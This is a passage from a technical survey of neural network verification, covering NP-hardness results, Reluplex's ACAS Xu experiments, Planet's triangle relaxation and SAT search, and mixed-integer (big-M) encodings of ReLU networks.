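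The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. The original argument takes the violating input as the evidence, since anyone can check it by running the network once. But an input is a list of real numbers, and the argument does not show that they can be written down in a practical number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the nodes as evidence, which take only one bit per ReLU. Once the phases are known, a single LP shows whether a violating input exists. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills the gap in the original argument by showing that if an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one short enough to write down.

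The theorem is thus correct, although the 2017 proof was not. In the repaired argument, the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of phase combinations to check is bounded.

Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved a corresponding result for verifying that an output stays below a threshold, over any input region that contains an open set. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time of simple enumeration already grows almost as slowly as possible with the number of inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) found that extremely narrow networks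 are also hard to verify.

These results all concern the worst case, which can be misleading. The problems on which simplex takes exponential time, for example, become easy on average after slight random changes to the numbers. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that verification differs in this respect if a standard assumption about randomised algorithms holds. Under that assumption, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even with random noise on every weight and bias. This does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify, so Reluplex's performance on those has to be tested by experiment.

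### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The system originally looked up a score for each advisory in a table covering 120 million situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and a replacement for the table had to be smaller than about 120 MB to run on existing ones.

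A neural network trained to approximate the table took up only 2.4 MB. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it led to fewer near-collisions, about 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55 for the table. But it took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

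Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype, in which each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. Its five outputs score the advisories, and the lowest score is best. The networks that Julian and colleagues describe in 2018 have 45 nodes per hidden layer, or 270 in total, so the 2017 proofs do not apply to them.

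The designers wanted to rule out wrong advisories in situations that fell between the ones they had simulated. The networks were also a good test for Reluplex because they had a real purpose, were small enough for it to handle, and an expert could say how they ought to behave. They later became a shared benchmark for the field.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues first ran Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, and only Reluplex solved them all. They then tested ten properties that describe sensible behaviour in particular situations. In the table, "Clear" means "clear of conflict", and the times exclude runs that timed out.

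| Property | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 394,517 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear" is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved on all | 28,156 |
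| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear" is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved on all | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 40,102 |
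| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 19,944 |

Each situation is a precise range of inputs. For property 1, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.

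Reluplex answered 166 of 171 queries, each of which tested one property on one network. It proved the property in 130 cases and reported a violation in 36. The networks had 300 ReLUs each, compared with about 20 hidden nodes in earlier work. This was a substantial advance, but it required a lot of computing time. Proving property 1 took about 2.7 hours per network on average, and property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Property 4, which covers a small range of situations, took about five minutes per network.

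The search was feasible because Reluplex did not need to choose a phase for every node, which would have made the chains of nested splits 300 deep. On average, the deepest chain was 47 splits for property 1 and 69 for property 8, the property with the deepest chains.

The size of the input region probably explains much of the variation in difficulty. Property 7, which timed out, allows any direction and heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet, and the full range of speeds. Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout to this large region and to the particular network.

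The two properties with violations had very different results. Checking property 8 exposed a real fault, since Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither of the permitted advisories and disagreed with the original table. The designers had already seen signs of this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

The authors decided that the behaviour that violated property 2 was acceptable. The 36 networks are those for which the previous advisory was a turn, and they tend strongly to repeat that advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the property rather than the networks. According to *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), rounding had also produced false counterexamples on two of the networks.

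That paper introduced ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region into progressively smaller pieces and computes bounds on the output for each. ReluVal finished property 6 in 47 seconds, compared with 61 hours for Reluplex on the authors' computer, and property 7 in about two and a half hours. On property 2 it was only about 5% faster. Part of the difference comes from ReluVal running in parallel on a machine with 16 processor cores. Later the same year, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reported that ReluVal's successor, Neurify, took 21 seconds on property 5, compared with over six hours for Reluplex. The 2017 times therefore reflect the first method that worked on these networks more than the difficulty of the queries.

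### Robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They arbitrarily chose five inputs and checked whether the best advisory stays the same when each input value changes by up to a given radius, using five radii between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Input | Largest radius proved robust | Smallest radius with a violation | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 |
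| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 |

All 25 queries finished. Testing more radii between 0.025 and 0.05 would narrow down where inputs 1 and 4 stop being robust. The authors expected such limits to vary between inputs and thought acceptable values would have to be set individually.

Julian and colleagues scaled each input to a range of 1 before training. If these radii use the same scale, a radius of 0.1 allows each input to change by a tenth of its full range. A change of advisory within such a region isn't necessarily a mistake, because the situation may have changed enough to justify it.

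The time needed rose steeply with the radius. For input 5, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. In a larger region, more nodes can be in either phase, so bound tightening settles fewer of them before the search begins.

Results for five inputs on one network give little evidence of how robust the ACAS Xu networks are overall. A more general property, which the authors call global robustness, requires that for any two inputs that differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε. Reluplex can check this by placing two copies of the network side by side and searching for a pair of inputs that violates the condition. This check doubles the number of ReLUs and is no longer restricted to a small region, and the authors completed it only on small networks.

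### Limits the authors acknowledged

Katz and colleagues named scalability as the first thing to improve, through better strategies for applying the rules and better analysis of contradictions. They also thought the approach could work for other piecewise linear functions, such as max-pooling, but had not tried it. The Stanford group later replaced Reluplex with a new tool, Marabou. Other researchers have continued to adapt the original method, most recently to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

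They suggested two ways to deal with rounding. A solver could repeat the decisive steps of a floating-point run in exact arithmetic, or it could produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) pursued the second idea for simplex-based verifiers.

The ten properties concern the advice a network gives at a single moment. Proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move and on later advisories. Other researchers had already taken these factors into account when analysing an earlier, table-based controller from the same family, to identify situations in which collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine that analysis with their own.

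## Planet: SAT search guided by a linear relaxation

Reluplex first solves a query while largely ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs them one by one. Planet, which Ehlers published three months later, gives the LP solver a linear relaxation of every ReLU from the start. The relaxation is a set of linear constraints that admits every behaviour of the network and some that the network can't produce. If the relaxation contains no violation, the property holds and Planet doesn't need to search. Otherwise, a SAT solver chooses phases for the nodes, and an LP solver checks whether the relaxation still has a solution with the phases chosen so far.

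Ehlers explained the reasoning behind this design in the 2019 lecture slides *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*. Choosing the integer values is usually the hard part of a mixed-integer problem, so a verifier should leave as much work as possible to the linear solver. Adding constraints that the problem already implies can therefore help if they reduce the number of case splits.

### The triangle relaxation

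A ReLU node has input c and output d = max(0, c), where c lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. It needs an approximation only if l < 0 < u, because otherwise the bounds fix its phase.

For such a node, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph, and so the closest an LP can come to it, is the triangle with those three points as its corners. Its sides give three linear constraints:

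- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c - l)/(u - l)

The first two hold for every ReLU. The third describes the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u - l, so its slope is u/(u - l). The ReLU's graph never rises above this line because it bends upwards between the two endpoints.

With l = -1 and u = 3, for example, the third constraint becomes d ≤ 3(c + 1)/4. At c = 1 the true output is 1, but the relaxation allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The error is largest at c = 0, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows up to 0.75. The triangle has an area of u × |l|/2, so halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter. Much of Planet's work before the search therefore goes into narrowing the bounds.

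Reluplex also relaxes the ReLUs when it runs simplex, but more loosely. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) points out that Reluplex's only upper limit on d is u, which would allow an output of 3 at c = 1 in the example above. The paper also shows that letting the 0-1 variable in the usual MILP encoding of a ReLU take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle.

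Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than the triangle if it uses only the bounds on c. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) obtained a tighter one in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* by using the individual terms of the weighted sum c. Their relaxation can require exponentially many inequalities, but a solver can quickly find and add only the ones it needs.

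Salman and colleagues also measured how much a verifier can prove with the best relaxation of each layer and no search. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, they compared the distance within which this method proved an image robust with the distance at which an attack found an adversarial example. The attack distance was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the proven distance. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed closer examples, but the result suggests that a relaxation like Planet's leaves many queries undecided without a search.

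### Max-pooling nodes

Unlike Reluplex, Planet accepts max-pooling nodes directly. The phase of such a node is the input that supplies the maximum, so a node with 16 inputs has 16 possible phases. Reluplex users would have to rewrite the node as a combination of ReLUs. In the construction that Bunel and colleagues describe, a 16-input node takes 15 pairwise comparisons with two ReLUs each, or 30 ReLUs in total.

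Let c₁ to cₖ be the inputs of a max-pooling node, l₁ to lₖ their lower bounds, and d its output. Ehlers approximates the node with these constraints:

- d ≥ cᵢ for every input i
- d ≤ (c₁ - l₁) + … + (cₖ - lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ)

The second constraint is valid because none of the differences cᵢ - lᵢ can be negative. If input j is the largest, then d = lⱼ + (cⱼ - lⱼ). Replacing the first lⱼ with the largest lower bound and adding the other differences cannot decrease this sum.

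Ehlers described these as the tightest linear constraints possible, but Salman and colleagues observe that they are not optimal. Suppose a node has two inputs, c₁ between 0 and 1 and c₂ between 0 and 2. If both inputs are 1, the true output d is 1, but Ehlers's constraints allow d to be as high as 2. Adding the constraint d ≤ 1 + c₂/2, which holds for every permitted pair of inputs, would lower that limit to 1.5.

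*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) added constraints of this kind and noted that researchers had not yet agreed on a standard relaxation for max-pooling. Planet's looser version still includes every true behaviour, so its proofs remain correct, but Planet may have to split more often.

### Refining the bounds

The triangle requires bounds on the input of every node. Planet first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, passing the range of each input through the network layer by layer. It then builds the relaxation of the whole network, adds the constraints of the query, and solves two LPs per node to find the smallest and largest values the node can take. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which may give narrower bounds, so Planet repeats the process.

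Query B shows the effect. It asks whether the toy network, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), can produce an output y of at least 0.5 when x lies between -0.25 and 0.25. Suppose that Planet starts with loose bounds of -1 and 1 on the input of each hidden node. The triangles then limit the outputs f₁ and f₂ of the two nodes as follows:

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

f₂ ≤ (-x + 1)/2

Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which does not rule out y = 0.5. For example, the relaxation allows x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.25, although the real network outputs 0 at x = 0.

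Minimising and maximising the input of each hidden node under the constraint on x gives the new bounds -0.25 and 0.25. The triangles shrink accordingly:

f₁ ≤ (x + 0.25)/2

f₂ ≤ (-x + 0.25)/2

Now the sum is at most 0.25. This contradicts the requirement that y be at least 0.5, so the LP has no solution and the query is UNSAT without a single split. Reluplex needed one. (Interval arithmetic would have found the narrower bounds immediately in such a small network, but in deeper networks it often gives much looser bounds than the LPs.)

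Tracking only the range of each node cannot exclude y = 0.5. The triangle constraints exclude it because they still contain x, which has opposite signs in the two inequalities and cancels out when they are added.

Including the query's constraints in these LPs can narrow the bounds much further, because the bounds then have to cover only the permitted inputs that could violate the property. Ehlers's lecture slides give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The first hidden node computes ReLU(3x₁ - x₂), the second computes ReLU(-x₁ + 2x₂), and the output y is their sum. The query is whether y can be at least 2.5.

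| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | After one round of LPs | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 |
| Input of the first hidden node | -1 to 3 | -0.05 to 3 | 1.04 to 3 |
| Input of the second hidden node | -1 to 2 | -1 to 1.69 | -1 to 1.32 |
| y | 0 to 5 | 2.5 to 3.585 | 2.5 to 3.258 |

After the first round, the output of the first hidden node is at least 0.709 in any solution, so the node must be active. Planet can replace the node's triangle with the exact equation for the active phase, which makes the second round more effective. The upper bound on y also approaches the true maximum of 3. The query is SAT, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 3.

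The second hidden node could still be in either phase. Ehlers stresses that refinement is only a preprocessing step and normally leaves some nodes undecided. Planet stops refining when the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total. On large networks it also stops after 5,000 updates, provided it has updated every node's bounds at least three times.

Other researchers have returned to the idea of including the property. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* cites recent studies in which constraints on the network's output tightened the bounds on its nodes and significantly improved precision.

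### The search

If the refined relaxation still has a solution, that solution may be false, so Planet starts to fix phases. It gives the SAT solver two true-or-false variables for each ReLU, one per phase, and one variable for each input of a max-pooling node. The initial clauses require each node to have exactly one phase. Planet then repeats the following steps.

The SAT solver begins with unit propagation, which derives the phases that its clauses imply. If the clauses contradict each other, it backtracks and learns a new clause as usual.

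Next, Planet infers phases from the network itself by passing the bounds through it again, taking into account the phases chosen so far. In Ehlers's example, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling node. The output of the first lies between 0 and 1.5, and that of the second between 0.1 and 2. The second ReLU must be active because its output is always positive. If the solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output becomes 0. The second must then supply the maximum, which fixes the phase of the max-pooling node.

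The same reasoning works backwards. If the max-pooling node must output at least 0.5 and the first ReLU is inactive, the second has to be active. This step takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving an LP takes. Planet therefore alternates between this step and unit propagation until neither finds any new phases.

Planet calls the LP solver only at this point. It adds the constraints for the phases chosen so far to the relaxation and checks whether a solution exists. If none exists, no choice of phases for the remaining nodes can produce one, so Planet adds a clause that forbids the chosen combination.

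Shorter clauses rule out more of the search space. Suppose Planet has fixed the phases of ten ReLUs when it finds a contradiction. A clause that forbids this combination of ten phases excludes 1/1,024 of the possible phase assignments. If two of the ten phases are enough to cause the contradiction, a clause that forbids that pair excludes a quarter of the assignments.

Planet finds such smaller groups by elastic filtering, a method from 1991. It gives the constraints of each chosen phase a slack variable that measures how far the LP solution violates them. The LP solver then minimises a weighted sum of these slacks. Planet fixes the largest slack at zero, which enforces that phase again, and re-solves the LP. It repeats this until the LP has no solution. The phases whose slacks are fixed at zero are then contradictory by themselves, and the new clause contains only these phases.

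Elastic filtering requires solving several additional LPs, whereas SMT solvers usually find the cause of a conflict with less computation. Ehlers considered the SMT solvers' method less suitable here because the relaxation contains so many constraints that don't depend on any choice of phase. His evidence was that the SMT solver Yices was slower, but this evidence is indirect because Yices also differs from Planet in other ways.

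If the LP has a solution, Planet tries to get information from that too, by having the LP solver minimize the total output of the undecided ReLUs, with the outputs of undecided max-pooling nodes weighted a tenth as much. This pushes the ReLUs towards the lower sides of their triangles, where the relaxation agrees with the real ReLU function. Many of them usually end up there, each with a definite phase.

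Planet stores this combination of phases as feasible. If the SAT solver later chooses only phases from it, the same LP solution still works and Planet can skip the check. If some undecided ReLU has a positive output in the solution even though the LP solver has minimised the total, at least one of the undecided ReLUs must be active. Planet adds this as a new clause only if the values of the max-pooling nodes in the solution are also valid.

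If no new clause affects the current choice and some nodes remain undecided, the SAT solver branches by choosing a phase for one of them. Planet then runs an ordinary SAT solver to check that all the clauses can still be satisfied together, and reverses the choice if they cannot. It reports UNSAT when the clauses exclude every assignment.

### Why a complete choice of phases gives an exact answer

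Once every node has a phase, the LP is exact. For an inactive ReLU, Planet requires the input to be at most 0 and the output to equal 0. For an active one, the output must equal the input, and both must be at least 0. For a max-pooling node, the output must equal the chosen input and be at least as large as the others. These constraints describe one linear region of the network, so any solution consists of an input and the output the network computes for it. If the solution also satisfies the constraints of the query, it is a counterexample.

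The published constraint for an active ReLU has its inequality sign reversed. It requires the output to be at least the input, which the relaxation already requires, so the node would keep its triangle relaxation even after the solver had fixed its phase. The constraint should instead require the output to be at most the input. This is probably a misprint, since Ehlers found no differences between Planet's answers and those of Yices on the same queries.

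With this correction, the algorithm is sound and complete. Every clause that Planet adds excludes only combinations that the real network cannot produce in a violation. There are finitely many combinations, and the search ends when it has found a violation or excluded them all. However, the program uses floating-point arithmetic with a fixed margin of 0.0001, so its answers are less certain than they would be with exact arithmetic.

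Planet reports SAT only after it has chosen a phase for every node. Reluplex can stop as soon as its repairs produce a valid solution, even if it has never split most nodes. Bunel and colleagues consider Planet's lack of such a shortcut a weakness, along with its lack of a rule of its own for choosing which node to split first. Planet uses the general-purpose rule of the SAT solver MiniSat, which ignores how a node affects the network's output.

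They identify another weakness in how Planet uses its bounds. Planet computes the triangles before the search and doesn't rebuild them after a split, although the narrower bounds in each branch would make them smaller. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu queries, Planet took about 1.5 milliseconds per case. A variant that recalculated all the bounds after every split took 1.69 seconds per case but needed far fewer cases, and it solved significantly more of the full set of queries. Some of that advantage may come from the variant's commercial LP solver, because Planet uses the free solver GLPK.

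Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Like Planet, it combines clause learning with an approximation of the network, although they present this as a difference from earlier verifiers. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT also chooses phases, derives their consequences, checks them with an approximation and LPs, and learns a clause from each conflict.

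### Predicting vehicle collisions

Ehlers tested Planet on a laptop processor with a single thread, using two kinds of network that he had trained himself. The first network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the relative position of the vehicles in two dimensions, the speed and starting direction of the second vehicle, and how fast each vehicle turns. The training data were 3,000 simulated cases, half of them collisions. Ehlers left out near misses, in which only the safety margins around the vehicles overlapped.

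The network has a layer of 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer with four inputs per node, 19 ReLUs, and two output nodes that are also ReLUs. The 2019 slides list 59 ReLUs, 19 max-pooling nodes and two linear nodes, so the two sources apparently describe the first 40 nodes and the outputs differently. Of 100 training attempts, 86 produced a network that classified all 3,000 cases correctly.

The queries measured local robustness, meaning how far all six inputs could change without changing the prediction. For each of the first 100 cases, Ehlers searched for this limit between 0 and 0.05, repeatedly halving the interval until he knew the limit to within 0.002. This took five queries per case, or 500 in total, each with a time limit of one hour.

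Yices and Gurobi were too slow for practical use on these queries with only the basic encoding. Both became much faster when Ehlers added the constraints from Planet's relaxation. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster in most cases. The relaxation therefore accounts for much of Planet's advantage over the basic encodings. Ehlers reported the running times but not the robustness limits, so the results are little evidence of how reliable the network was.

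The 500 queries later became a shared but fairly easy benchmark. When Bunel and colleagues ran them on a faster processor, most of the tools they tested answered every query within about 10 seconds, and Planet and Reluplex were among the fastest. Many of the queries lie very close to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT because of how Ehlers generated them, so they are more useful for finding wrong answers than for comparing speed.

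### Reading handwritten digits

The second network classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It is a simplified version of LeNet with 95.05% accuracy on test images. Its layers are as follows:

| Layer | Nodes | Connections into each node | Phases per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 | – | – |
| Convolutional (linear) | 507 | 16 | – |
| Max-pooling | 48 | 16 | 16 |
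| ReLU | 8 | 48 | 2 |
| ReLU output | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Ehlers gives the total as 1,341 nodes, although these layers add up to 1,357. He also gives the number of phase combinations as 16⁴⁸ × 2⁸ × 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁶², but the product is 2²¹⁰, or about 10⁶³. The printed result would be correct if each max-pooling node had eight inputs, but the stated total of 9,344 connections fits only if each has 16.

The network is easier to verify than one might expect from its total number of nodes, because only 66 of them have phases. Of these, 18 are ReLUs, compared with 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. The difficulty comes mainly from the max-pooling nodes and the large number of inputs.

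Ehlers first used Planet to search for an image that the network would classify as a 2 with high confidence, meaning that the score for 2 had to exceed every other score by a given amount.

| Required lead | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| 30 | image found | 32 minutes 35 seconds |
| 35 | no answer | timed out after 4 hours |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 minutes 41 seconds |

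The largest possible lead is therefore at least 30 and less than 50. Planet was fast when the required lead was well below or well above this range, and slow or unsuccessful in between. Gurobi also failed to answer the query for a lead of 35 within four hours, even with Planet's constraints. Bunel and colleagues later found that properties that hold or fail by a small margin are also the hardest to settle with other verifiers and networks.

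The next experiment tested whether noise could make the network read a particular 3 as a 4. Pixels near the edge of the image were fixed, and each of the others could change by up to 8% of the full brightness range. Planet proved in 1 minute 46.8 seconds that no such noise could do this. With a limit of 12%, it timed out after four hours. Its output showed that it was learning long conflict clauses, which rule out little of the search space.

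These results cover only one image and one wrong label. A proof of local robustness for that image would also have to rule out the other eight digits.

Ehlers then tried a more realistic type of noise, such as a stain on scanned paper. He did not limit how much a pixel could change, but required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5% of the brightness range. The pixels near the edge stayed fixed, so the change could grow gradually towards the middle of the image, up to about half the range. Planet proved in 9 minutes 2.4 seconds that no noise of this kind makes the network read the 3 as a 4.

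This proof covers much larger changes than the attempt that timed out at 12%, although it excludes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Because Planet accepts any linear constraints on the inputs, the user can describe the disturbances likely in practice, and these additional constraints may make the query easier to solve.

### The cost of the linear programs

Ehlers acknowledged that Planet was still "quite fragile" and often timed out on difficult properties. He had simplified LeNet because each LP took more than 30 minutes to solve. At that speed, one round of refinement with two LPs per node would take about 56 days for 1,341 nodes, and the full network has more nodes than that.

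Bunel and colleagues confirmed that Planet was too slow for larger image networks. They tested it on two digit-recognition networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, using queries that a MILP solver had answered within 100 seconds. Planet answered none of them in that time.

Many later verifiers keep the upper side of the triangle and replace the two lower sides with a single line. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), for example, the lower line is d ≥ αc, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With one line above and one below, a verifier can calculate bounds layer by layer by substituting one linear expression into the next, without an LP solver. These bounds are usually looser than those from the full triangle, but they take far less time to compute. The triangle remains a standard reference point, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable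 Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares its relaxation with it.

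## Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

Reluplex and Planet each use a search procedure written specifically for neural networks. Several other groups in 2017 mainly wrote a translation of the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which they gave to a commercial solver such as CPLEX or Gurobi. These solvers already combined linear programming with a search over yes-or-no choices, and could spread the search over many processor cores. Any later improvement to the solver would also speed up verification.

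A MILP solver can also maximise or minimise a quantity, so it can compute in one run how far an input can change before its label changes. Reluplex and Planet return only yes or no, so measuring this distance with them takes a series of queries, as in Ehlers's collision tests. If the user stops the MILP solver early, it still reports lower and upper bounds on the distance.

### The big-M encoding

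Let c be the input of a ReLU node and d = max(0, c) its output. Cheng and colleagues add a variable p, which must be 0 or 1 and represents the node's phase, and a constant M large enough that c always lies between -M and M. Six linear constraints then describe the node:

| Constraint | If p = 1 (active) | If p = 0 (inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 |
| d ≥ c | d ≥ c | d ≥ c |
| c ≤ pM | c ≤ M, always true | c ≤ 0 |
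| c ≥ -(1 - p)M | c ≥ 0 | c ≥ -M, always true |
| d ≤ c + (1 - p)M | d ≤ c | d ≤ c + M, no restriction on d = 0 |
| d ≤ pM | d ≤ M, always true | d ≤ 0 |

If p is 1, d must be both at least c and at most c, so it equals c, and c cannot be negative. If p is 0, d must be 0 and c cannot be positive. These are the two phases of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact. In each phase, the constant M makes the other phase's constraints too loose to exclude anything. At c = 0, p can take either value. Cheng and colleagues overlook this in their proof, but d is 0 in both cases.

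Four of the constraints are enough, because they imply the other two: c ≤ d and d ≤ pM give c ≤ pM, while d ≥ 0 and d ≤ c + (1 - p)M give c ≥ -(1 - p)M. Lomuscio and Maganti use only these four, as do Dutta and colleagues, and both set the binary variable to 1 for the inactive phase.

The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so a network with n ReLUs becomes a linear program with n additional binary variables, or fewer if the bounds on some nodes fix them as active or inactive.

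Other kinds of node need their own encodings. Cheng and colleagues break a max-pooling node with four inputs into maxima of two values each. *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), the first version of the MIT paper, instead gives each input of a max-pooling node a 0-1 variable and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1.

Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which is nonlinear because it uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that they could leave it out, because one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α, which is a linear constraint on the scores.

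### Branch and bound, and why the size of M matters

Branch and bound starts from the LP in which every p can take any value between 0 and 1. If the solver is maximising an output, this LP gives an upper bound on the true maximum, and splitting lowers that bound until it meets the best solution found so far.

How good the first limit is depends on M. With a fractional p, the output of a node has two upper limits that involve p:

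d ≤ pM

d ≤ c + (1 - p)M

Adding the inequalities eliminates p and gives 2d ≤ c + M, so d ≤ (c + M)/2. The solver can reach this limit by setting p = (c + M)/(2M).

In the toy network, the hidden nodes have the inputs x and -x, and the output y is the sum of their outputs f₁ and f₂. The relaxed encoding therefore allows

f₁ ≤ (x + M)/2

f₂ ≤ (-x + M)/2

and y can be as large as M. With M = 1 the first LP gives a limit of 1, and with M = 10 it gives a limit of 10, although the network is the same.

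Suppose the solver has to find the largest y for x between -0.25 and 0.25. The true answer is 0.25.

| M | Limit on y from the first LP | After splitting on one node | After splitting on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | not needed | not needed |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.125 | 0.25 |

With M = 0.25, the solver can stop after one LP once it has tried x = 0.25, because the network's output there equals the limit. With either of the larger values, it must solve seven LPs: one at the start, two after the first split and four after the second. A commercial solver would probably tighten M automatically in an example this small. Larger networks have far more combinations to rule out, so a weak first limit can add a lot of solving time.

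An M that is too small makes the encoding wrong. If x ranges from -1 to 1 and M is 0.4, the constraints limit y to 0.4, so the solver would report that y cannot reach 0.5, although y is 0.5 when x is 0.5. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns against this mistake and notes that a very large M causes numerical problems.

Many solvers accept indicator constraints, such as "if p = 0, then d ≤ 0", and work out suitable constants themselves, so users don't have to choose M by hand. Fischetti and Jo wrote their model this way. Not every solver has this feature. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes converting indicator constraints back to big-M constraints so that the solver SYMPHONY could read them.

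### From one constant to two bounds

A single M has to cover both the lowest and the highest value of c, even if one of them is close to zero. Tjeng and Tedrake instead use the node's lower bound l and upper bound u directly. If l < 0 < u, the two constraints that involve p become

d ≤ c - l(1 - p)

d ≤ up

while d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c stay the same.

Letting p take fractions now gives a tighter result. The constraint d ≤ up requires p to be at least d/u. Because l is negative, raising p lowers the other limit on d, so that limit is loosest when p is exactly d/u. Substituting this value gives

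d ≤ c - l + ld/u

which rearranges to

d ≤ u(c - l)/(u - l)

This is the upper side of the triangle that Ehlers used in Planet. The other two sides are d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c, so the relaxed MILP encoding and Planet's relaxation are identical when a node has the same bounds in both. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) derives the "Planet relaxation" by relaxing the MILP encoding, and describes the MILP formulation as the root of many verification algorithms.

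For a node with bounds of -1 and 3, a single M would have to be 3. At c = 1, the encoding with a single M allows an output of up to 2, while the triangle allows up to 1.5.

Planet and the MILP verifiers could thus start from much the same point. They differed in how they searched, how tight they made the bounds, and which problems they solved.

| Authors | What the solver computes | Limits on the nodes | Solver | Hidden nodes in the largest network tested |
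|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Smallest change that makes any confident classification ambiguous | Interval arithmetic, then small MILPs | CPLEX 12.7 | 70 (300 when checking one input) |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | Whether the network can produce a given output | One large M | Gurobi 7.0 | 512 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Largest and smallest output | One large M | Gurobi | 1,500 |
| Tjeng and Tedrake | Smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label | Interval arithmetic or MILPs | Gurobi 7.0.2 | 72 |
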